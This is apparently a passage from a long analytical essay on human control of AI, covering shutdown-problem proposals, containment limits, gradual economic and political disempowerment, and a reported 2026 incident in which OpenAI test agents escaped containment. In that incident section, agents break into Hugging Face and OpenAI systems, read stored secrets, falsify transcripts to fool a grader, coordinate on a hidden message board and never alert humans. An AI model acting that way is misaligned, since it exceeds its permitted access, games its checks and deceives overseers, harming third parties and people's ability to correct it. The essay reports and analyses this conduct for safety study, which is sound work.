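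The philosopher Elliott Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this means giving up a lot that they value. He proposes dropping one of the conditions, so that agents would have preferences between two lives of the same length but none between a longer life and a shorter one. They then wouldn't give up anything to change when people switch them off. He and his co-authors have trained simple agents to behave roughly this way in small grid worlds. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson suggest building agents whose only final goal is to shut down, so that a dangerous one would shut itself down. They recognise that it might also threaten people to make them switch it off.

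These proposals answer the claim that corrigibility is impossible in principle, but they do much less to solve the practical problem. Designers can write a preference into a mathematical agent, but developers can only train a language model to have it and then run tests. A system that was waiting for a better moment to resist control would also pass those tests.

### The argument from computability

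If people can't rely on a system to cooperate, they could try to contain it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue against this in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), using Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever.

Suppose a perfect safety checker could always determine whether running a given program would harm people. Take any harmless program T, and write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly if T stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether T stops. We could do the same for every other harmless program. Turing proved that no method can do this for all such programs, so there can be no perfect checker.

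The proof is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence. The same argument shows that no program can tell in every case whether another will ever print the letter "a". Engineers still prove useful things about particular programs, such as those that control trains, by choosing programs simple enough to check. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it permits one that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including many harmless ones.

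Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle somebody could check every state they can reach, though this could take longer than the age of the universe. And people can contain a system without predicting everything it will do, just as a prison governor uses walls and guards to hold prisoners without predicting everything they will try. But in practice, the systems people most want to use are too complex to prove safe, so safety depends on whether the containment works and whether anybody notices when it fails.

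### How containment failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain AI agents it was testing on ExploitGym, where agents have to break into practice programs by using a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. The company had reduced some safeguards to measure what the agents could do, but meant to keep most of them apart from one another and off the internet. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

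According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during tests before release. These disclosures can't show how often this happens unless we also know how many tests passed without such an incident.

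OpenAI saw parts of the problem long before it understood all of it. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the testing goes on |
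| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage; the security team rebuilds the affected service and, without realising its significance, wipes an earlier message board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that autonomous AI agents attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
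| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that the attackers were its own agents |

Almost eight weeks passed between the first observation and the discovery. The people who handled the outage in July didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI finally made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it already had. Of the four abilities that steering requires, OpenAI first lost the ability to know what was being done, and it couldn't use the other three until it recovered that one.

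Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly a search for information about an automatic grader. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. No OpenAI model had ever found a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they believed that the grader would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they set out to learn how to fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader, though another AI sorted the sample and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully. The real grader looked only at the code, so the agents gained nothing.

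This fits the idea that very different goals call for similar means, since an interest in a test score was enough to make agents seek credentials and computer access. It doesn't suggest that they wanted power for its own sake, and they didn't seem especially interested in deceiving people. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all small and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grader. But the same methods would have misled a human reader, and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

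Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". In the off-switch game, an AI that cared about people's wishes and had such doubts would have waited for permission. The agents had no obvious way to reach a person, though, and some asked on the message board instead. One proposed emailing a researcher to get access to his data, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first dropped the idea.

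The case also bears on whether AI systems would act as rivals that inform people about each other. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Only three to six of the roughly 1,300 transcripts show an agent considering whether to alert a human, and no agent did so. Some agents gave up their chance of passing to gather information for the rest. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. Systems with different training might behave differently, but people can't assume that one AI will report another.

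The investigators ran into the same problem. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have. OpenAI didn't pay them but could remove confidential information from their report. They reviewed little from outside 7 to 13 July.

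OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and has since tightened its controls. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company now scrutinizes its agents' chains of thought much more closely, though this method has become less reliable with Astra. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, includes the finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used in the public version of ChatGPT. The July figures are therefore weak evidence of how a product behaves in ordinary use, but better evidence of what can happen inside a laboratory, where new models run first and with fewer restrictions. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

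These agents were far from superintelligent. They misunderstood how the test worked and got in each other's way, and an outside process shut down most of them at once. Hugging Face then locked out the rest. People regained control, but the agents had barely tried to hide or to stop people from intervening, so this is weak evidence that the same measures would work on a system that did try. The failure to notice the agents is more troubling, because a more capable system would presumably be harder to notice. But that failure was partly organisational, and a company can fix it without being smarter than its AI.

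### What would a willing superintelligence do for us?

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would struggle to instruct a superintelligence sensibly even if all the controls worked and it sincerely tried to follow their instructions. He expects such a system to have options that no human could have imagined. Since he can't illustrate those options directly, he imagines humans who serve ants and tells the story in seven short memoirs. He uses "alignment" to mean doing what the ants want in the ants' own terms, rather than looking after them as humans think best.

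In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They never develop a theory of disease, because no ant could ask for one, so when an infection kills the ants, the humans don't know what to do. In the second, the humans have more freedom and a drive to kill anteaters near the colonies, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms to supply more of them to kill. The ants can't object, because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer points out that most warnings about misdirected AI describe disasters that people can picture. A real disaster might be as incomprehensible to people as the farms are to the ants.

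The next three memoirs add restrictions to prevent this. In the first, the humans may study whatever they like but do only the usual tasks. In the second, they may only inform the ants. In the third, they may take only actions that an ant would recognise. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies and lead infected ants away from the others, but they may not use an antifungal because no ant could understand it, and many colonies die. The restrictions keep the ants in charge but rule out most of the help that the humans could have given.

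The remaining two memoirs lift most restrictions. In one, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may change it, but everything else is allowed, and humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, which don't know what a planet is. In the other, a council of humans debates what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides to send some of the ants travelling at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want, because an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant. The council would end up relying on its own view of what is good for them.

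The comparison with ants exaggerates the problem in one respect. Unlike ants, people can ask questions. They have language, science and institutions, and can learn things that once seemed beyond them. Conitzer considers the reply that people, given enough time and help, could understand anything important that a superintelligence knew and so still contribute usefully to decisions. He finds it hard to be confident of this, noting that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its development. He thinks dangerous AI is more likely to be vastly superior in only some respects at first, and he accepts that current alignment research may suit that case well.

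People also make many good decisions without understanding how they will be carried out. A patient can choose between two treatments without knowing any pharmacology, as long as someone tells her honestly what each is likely to do. People could direct a superintelligence similarly, by choosing among results they understand, such as longer lives or cleaner air. They would need some way to check that the descriptions of those results were honest and left out nothing they would care about. For results that don't fit human concepts at all, they could only approve the system's account of what they would have wanted.

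## Who would direct finance and industry if AI ran them?

People could lose control of the economy even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. Companies would hand over one task after another because machines did the work better or more cheaply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail that this could happen without hidden goals, an intelligence explosion or a takeover, though any of these would make matters worse.

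### Why the economy serves people now

Markets don't inherently serve human welfare. According to Kulveit and colleagues, they serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and because the economy depends on people as workers and consumers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% goes to workers. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy without it.

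AI could remove the economy's need for human labor. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. A system that could do nearly all cognitive work would compete for the new tasks too. Households would then no longer get most of their money from wages, and they would buy a shrinking share of what the economy produces.

Several pressures push companies to replace people with AI. A firm that keeps people in every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Training an expert takes years, but a company can make as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers can run. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social insurance for their staff, while few comparable rules apply to software. If students and firms expect machines to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, so fewer people can do the work and companies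 depend more on the machines.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas, habits and stories have always needed people to spread them. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a successful creed could be. That limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on much of the culture. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now reproduce the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it survived partly because AI models reproduce it so easily.

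The third system is the state, which responds to its citizens partly because it needs their taxes, work and consent. The three systems can correct one another, since governments regulate markets and public opinion influences governments. But their influence on one another can also do harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway both the law and public attitudes.

Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax the AI firms and pay everyone an income. Households could buy things again, but they would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Any influence they still had over the economy would depend on their influence over the state.

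This argument better supports the claim that correction might fail than the claim that it will. Governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and raised tobacco taxes, against the wishes of a rich industry. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the state needed the voters, officials and doctors who brought this about.

They distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because most of the usual signs of trouble would be missing. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, even wages rise at first, and they collapse only shortly before machines can do everything.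 Good wages are therefore weak evidence that people are keeping their economic influence.

### Why owners might let go

Owners could refuse to let their companies run without them. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay OpenAI published in autumn 2026, explains why they might not. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, adapted it from a lecture he gave at Harvard on 22 October. The essay gives his own views, as do all posts on the blog he runs for the company, according to his launch post, *These Parchment Barriers*.

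Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods, all better than human competitors aided by AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have "a powerful incentive to take their hands off the wheel". If this happens throughout the world economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Ball grants that people might still do very well if the machines held them in high regard.

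Ball describes this future in order to reject it. He thinks the belief that such an outcome is inevitable is common in the AI industry, and he calls it the "silent consensus". "I despise the silent consensus," he told his audience, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He also conceded that many basic principles of liberalism may have to go if autonomous companies begin to beat human ones. A critical opinion piece, The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, reports that his remedies included limiting the power of AI systems and perhaps nationalising the industry.

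Prominent people in the industry deny holding this belief. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi reports that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has disavowed it, and quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling it "a terrible idea" to turn over governance to AI. Amodei distinguishes this from letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program, where he sees great benefits and some dangers. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about what happens when companies automate such tasks one by one, because people who sincerely oppose a handover could still help bring it about that way.

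Who ends up in charge depends largely on how much human direction slows a firm's growth. Kulveit and colleagues predict that those who resist the pressure to remove people will eventually lose their place to those who don't. Suppose that, among firms using AI, 90% of output comes from firms where people make the major decisions and 10% from firms where AI does. The AI-run firms grow 30% a year. After fifteen years, their share of output would be 17% if human direction lowered the other firms' annual growth by five percentage points, and 58% if it lowered it by twenty.

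So competition alone might take a long time to remove people who make a few important decisions a year, but little time to remove those who approve every price change. These numbers may understate the pressure to remove people, because a slower firm can lose its customers rather than just grow more slowly. They may also overstate it, since people sometimes catch expensive mistakes.

### Outgrowing the human economy

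AI-run firms could come to dominate the economy without driving any human-run firm out of business. Suppose AI-run firms produce 5% of total output, and their output grows 30% a year while the rest grows 3%.

| Year | Output of AI-run firms | Output of the rest | AI-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 5 | 19 | 110 | 14% |
| 10 | 69 | 128 | 35% |
| 15 | 256 | 148 | 63% |
| 20 | 950 | 172 | 85% |

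AI-run firms begin to produce more than half of total output during the thirteenth year. The human-run part of the economy never shrinks, and after fifteen years it is more than 50% larger than at the start. A baker or builder in that part might see only steady business. National statistics would also look unremarkable at first, since total output grows just over 4% in the first year.

The example leaves out prices, so it holds only if the 30% is growth in value rather than quantity. Farms produce far more than they did a century ago, but food got cheaper, and people in rich countries now spend a smaller share of their income on it. If AI-run firms made their products very cheap, their share of the economy's value could rise much more slowly than the quantity they produced.

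They would also need customers. By the fifteenth year, AI-run firms produce 256 while everyone else produces 148, so the human-run economy could not buy everything the AI-run firms made by selling its own output. The firms would have to trade with each other, invest in their own expansion, or sell to people who live on profits and government payments. Consumers would still influence what the firms made if most of the output went to them, but they would matter less each year if the firms mostly supplied one another.

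The AI-run firms' share of output in the table also doesn't measure their share of control, because all of them might faithfully obey human owners. But the owners would have to keep track of businesses whose combined output had grown about fiftyfold in fifteen years, with no more time to do it than before.

### Trading faster than people can think

For decades, finance has used machines that act too quickly for anyone to supervise each decision. Trading programs set prices in fractions of a second, and credit models help decide who can buy a house or expand a shop. Asset allocation, the choice of where to invest, matters most for steering because it determines which factories, laboratories and power stations will exist in ten years.

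The best-known failure is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. An American investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Other buyers withdrew. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day, and some shares sold for a penny.

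A safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover and regained most of the sudden loss within half an hour.

Chesterman (2026) writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that a trading algorithm can wipe a trillion dollars from markets in minutes. But Kirilenko and colleagues, whose study he cites, found that high-frequency traders worsened the crash they studied and did not cause it. Each program did roughly what its designers had built it to do, and the harm came from how the programs reacted to one another, so making each program follow its instructions more faithfully would not have prevented it.

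People kept some of the abilities needed to steer. The five-second pause took effect, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Understanding what had happened was much harder, and American regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of an event that lasted minutes.

They also introduced new circuit breakers, which are rules that stop trading automatically after a sharp price move. At first, trading in a large company's shares paused for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops trading across the whole market for fifteen minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the day. These market-wide breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, and the markets kept working. Circuit breakers can also cause problems, as on 24 August 2015, when nearly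 1,300 separate pauses made it hard to price investment funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

Circuit breakers are good evidence that people can keep some control over machines that act faster than they do, but the breakers rely on conditions that the rest of an AI-run economy might lack. Share trading passes through a small number of exchanges, which can halt it. A fifteen-minute pause in trading does little harm, whereas a long pause in automated lending or food distribution could leave firms without cash and shops without stock. Traders also use the pause to decide what shares are worth. If only AI systems understood the businesses well enough to judge their value, people could do little during a pause except restart the systems.

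Regulators are more worried about many AI systems acting alike than about a single system failing. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, warned that similar models could make markets move together. It also warned about dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and poor data or oversight. If ten funds each have a one-in-ten chance of selling heavily on a given day and decide independently, all ten will sell on one day in ten billion, but if they rely on the same model, it could be one day in ten.

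In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that a trading system might learn that it makes more money in a crisis and, without being told to, start acting in ways that make one more likely. A human trader might work this out too, but could go to prison for acting on it.

So far, people have kept most of the formal authority. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024 and found that 75% of those that responded were using AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partially understood it. These figures are two years old and rely on the firms' own descriptions, but they suggest that people can keep the right to approve decisions after losing some of the understanding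 they need to judge them.

### Factories that build factories

An intelligence explosion would produce better software on existing computers, but transforming industry would take machinery, materials and energy. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that physical production could develop a feedback loop of its own. At first, AI systems would direct human workers step by step, so that people with little training could do skilled jobs. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot-run factories would build more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar think such a system could double in size about once a year with present-day physical technology, and faster as the technology improved. They also discuss a later, much more speculative stage with tiny machines that multiply rapidly.

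If AI-run firms in the growth example doubled their output every year instead of growing 30%, they would go from 5% of total output to half in about four and a half years instead of nearly thirteen. Governments often take longer than four and a half years to plan and build a railway line.

Robots building robots can expand only as fast as the slowest essential part of the process. If robots could make 95% of a robot's inputs, but the supplier of the other 5% grew by 3% a year, robot production would soon slow to that rate unless somebody found a substitute. Mines, power lines and specialised machine tools all take time to build. These bottlenecks could also help people steer industry, because a government that grants land, permits and grid connections can refuse them.

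Kulveit and colleagues see the economy's dependence on people as people's main protection. In the stage when AI directs human workers, the bargaining power this gives people could outlast their understanding of the work. A technician who follows instructions through an earpiece is still indispensable, and she and her coworkers could shut the plant by walking out, but she might not know what the plant was making or why. They would have to decide whether to walk out without knowing much about what they were stopping.

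Automation could spread through supply chains. Critch and Russell, as Kulveit and colleagues summarise them, describe companies that automate and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those respond more quickly. For instance, a carmaker's purchasing system might request prices from fifty suppliers and place the order within a second. A supplier whose sales manager replied hours later would lose the order even if its price were lower. It could automate its sales department or look for customers willing to wait. If most firms automated, they could form what Critch and Russell call a "production web", a closed loop of companies with no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

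Ordinary firms already depend on suppliers they don't understand, but they can usually replace one that lets them down. That gets harder in a production web. A carmaker that brought back human buyers would find few people to deal with at other firms, so it could not easily return to the old way of working unless many other firms did too.

### Does owning the machines keep people in charge?

If people owned all of these companies, they would have a legal right to the profits and, by electing directors and voting on major decisions, to the final say. Whether they directed the companies would also depend on whether they understood those decisions well enough to judge them.

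A woman who owns and runs a bakery has all three. If she also has a pension in an index fund, she has a financial interest in thousands of companies, but the fund's managers usually vote on her behalf, and she probably can't name fifty of the companies. This works fairly well because other people understand the companies, including executives, analysts, journalists and rival investors. If AI systems took over those jobs too, shareholders could still vote, but they would rely on AI systems to explain what they were voting on.

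Even a vote based on good information might change little. If the shareholders of an AI-run shipping line voted to dismiss the system that runs it, and the human planners had left years ago, the only available replacement would be another AI system, perhaps from the same developer. The shareholders couldn't take over the work themselves. They could still give the new system different instructions, which would help as long as it followed them.

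Ownership can also lose its value as a source of power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Landowners could lose power while keeping their land because the new wealth was being made elsewhere. The example suggests that present shareholders could stay comfortable while control passed to whoever ran the fastest-growing firms. The comparison is imperfect because the entrepreneurs who displaced the landowners were human, whereas AI could be running these firms. Even if shareholders kept the income and votes from their shares, people who own no shares would have neither.

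AI systems might also become owners. A state can give almost anything legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Companies have it, and so do temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks most legal systems could extend it to AI systems, but that none has to and none should for now.

The usual argument for giving AI systems legal personality is that companies have it and are not human either. Chesterman replies that companies are groups of people, so courts can trace a company's decisions to somebody. Legal personality for an AI system could instead help people avoid responsibility. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which might own nothing.

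An AI that owned a great deal of property would create a different problem. It would not retire or die and would have no family to support, so it could reinvest everything it earned. Over time it might accumulate more than human owners, who spend some of their profits. And because it would legally own its property, people could not simply take that property back, as they can with authority they have delegated.

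Denying AI legal personhood would prevent this, but AI systems could still direct property that belongs to someone else. Software already makes contracts, and laws such as America's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognise them without treating the software as a person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could even set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members, though other lawyers dispute this.

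One of Chesterman's options is to let AI systems act on behalf of people in particular areas, such as trading or logistics, but never in the systems' own names. This would be useful because a court could give orders to the person behind any asset. But that person might have no idea what the system was doing in her name, or no practical way to run the business without it.

### Resistance and the pace of adoption

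In the account so far, people hand over one decision after another with little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this is the account's main weakness. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it down. People who lose their jobs or their independence may organise. He imagines a bloc of companies, workers and investors who depend on AI and defend it, opposed by a movement of people displaced by AI.

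He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI in China. Some countries might therefore restrict AI or reverse course while others carried on. If enough people come to believe that machines will soon take over, their reaction might also change how AI develops before any such machine exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

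Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that give up the economic benefits of AI to fall behind, so the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have lost the most influence. This is plausible if AI-run economies grow much faster, but a country doesn't have to be the richest to govern itself.

Jedlička's historical cases give mixed support to his view. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, show that people resist, but the machines stayed. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, largely because the studios still needed them. A strike is powerful only while employers depend on the strikers, and AI would remove that dependence. Resistance may therefore work best early, before most people feel much harm. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance will succeed. He notes that a failed revolt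 can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest broke out.

Another objection is that AI will change the economy slowly. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to change the world. The essay separates inventing AI methods from turning them into useful applications and from adopting those applications, and predicts that the large economic effects will take decades. It expects people and organisations to stay mainly in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI.

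In the growth example, a slower pace alone would only delay the result. If AI-run firms grew by 13% a year instead of 30%, they would have 17% of output after fifteen years and reach half after about 32. But the extra two decades would give people time to test safeguards, pass laws and train supervisors for the systems. The essay's other prediction, that people will move into controlling AI, is harder to rely on because it covers AI much more advanced than today's but not superintelligence, a concept the essay calls incoherent as usually described. The essay makes no forecast for what comes afterwards.

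The available adoption figures partly support both views. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of businesses that used AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. That share is small, which fits the slow view, but it more than doubled in under two years. The change has been much faster at Anthropic, where, by the company's own measure, Claude came to lead about a quarter of research and development within months.

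Ball finds some reassurance in the labour market. According to The Harvard Crimson, he argues that believers in the silent consensus would have predicted much higher unemployment and a much greater loss of human influence than we see now, had they known five or ten years ago what today's AI can do. This is evidence against the view that capable AI quickly displaces people, but weaker evidence against the view of Kulveit and colleagues, in which employment and wages can hold up until late in the process.

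Adoption surveys also don't show whether AI directs a company, because they count a firm in which one clerk uses a chatbot the same as a firm that lets AI choose its investments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures would show whether companies are just giving AI more tasks or letting it direct the business.

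## Who would hold political power if states no longer depended on human work?

If people kept control of the state, they might also keep control of the economy, because governments could tax, regulate or break up companies run by AI systems. Elections and laws give people some control of the state, and the rest comes from the state's need for their work. The state needs people to pay taxes, keep records, patrol the streets and fight wars, and any of them can refuse.

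### The power to refuse

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, head of the German government. The elected ministers fled, but civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. Army commanders had also refused to order their men to fire on the rebels, and their refusal had helped him at the start.

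Refusing an order can matter even if someone else carries it out. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the resignations caused an outcry, and Nixon left office ten months later. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites this case as an example of how people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders limits those in power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, the paper points out, but advanced AI could remove that need.

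| Whom rulers need | What rulers lose if these people refuse | What changes if AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Revenue | The state can live on taxes from AI companies |
| Soldiers | Force against rivals and crowds | Drones and robots obey whoever controls them |
| Clerks | The means to turn orders into permits, payments and arrests | Software processes whatever the ruler orders |
| Police | Control of the streets | Software identifies protesters and machines detain them |

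A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. Suppose 1,000 people have to know about a plan to seize power, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people have to know, that chance rises to about 90%.

AI systems could refuse too, but a million copies of one model would probably all respond to an illegal order in the same way, whereas in an army of a million people some would obey and others wouldn't. The model could be a stronger check than any human army if developers had trained it well, but it might be no check at all if they hadn't. Either way, the outcome would depend on a few people's decisions during training.

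A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has already raised the question of who can refuse a government's demands. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Anthropic would not agree to a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. In March 2026, Emil Michael, a senior defence official, complained that the Pentagon was "dependent on this one provider", which wanted to impose its own policy preferences. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain threat, and Anthropic sued. In this case a supplier had the power to refuse and used it to protect citizens, but citizens didn't choose the supplier and can't vote it out.

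### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work because most of their money comes from oil or minerals. Economists and political scientists have long studied the "resource curse", the tendency of such countries to do worse than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine (2025) apply this idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because it makes them money or because people can threaten their hold on power, and that AI could weaken both reasons.

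Schooling shows how the first reason works. Suppose a year of school costs the state 10,000 per pupil and raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by 40,000 in today's money. At a 30% tax rate, the state gets back 12,000, which is more than it spent. If AI does most jobs and the extra year raises earnings by only 4,000, the state gets back 1,200 and would need some other reason to run the school.

Pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, although few pensioners will ever work again. Pensioners vote, and many younger voters want to support them. So a state can keep looking after people who bring it no revenue, as long as their votes count. It is less clear whether votes would still count once the people in power no longer needed voters for anything else.

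The evidence from oil states is mixed. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, have had long-ruling autocrats, and earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

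Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Rulers of oil states tend to keep the money for themselves, but a credible threat of revolt can lead them to build a welfare state. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a state with advanced AI, which could spot most threats early and defeat an armed uprising with drones. They add that a ruler who gives in can return to repression later.

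Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Others reply that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took over much of the industry from foreign companies.

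Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. The OECD credits Norway's success to its institutions and policy decisions, and notes that Chile, which has copper and a very different history, also escaped the curse.

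Norway's example is encouraging for democracies that build strong institutions before AI revenue arrives. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and the state still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, and to staff its ministries and army. Even Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, needs people to pump the oil and guard its rulers. No government has yet been able to do without people altogether, so the resource curse could understate the danger. Oil also runs out, unlike AI, so rulers of oil states have a reason to develop other industries that rulers funded by AI would lack.

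Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. If that share rose towards the levels in oil states, it would be at most an early sign that governments were becoming less dependent on their people, since a government could rely on taxes from AI companies and still answer to voters.

### How a small group could take over

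Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a few people could use AI much more capable than today's to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. Most directly, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He might not need to break the law at first. In one of their scenarios, a government rushes to buy military robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which to obey if the two conflict. That omission matters only when he gives an illegal order, and by then the robots have replaced the soldiers who might have refused it.

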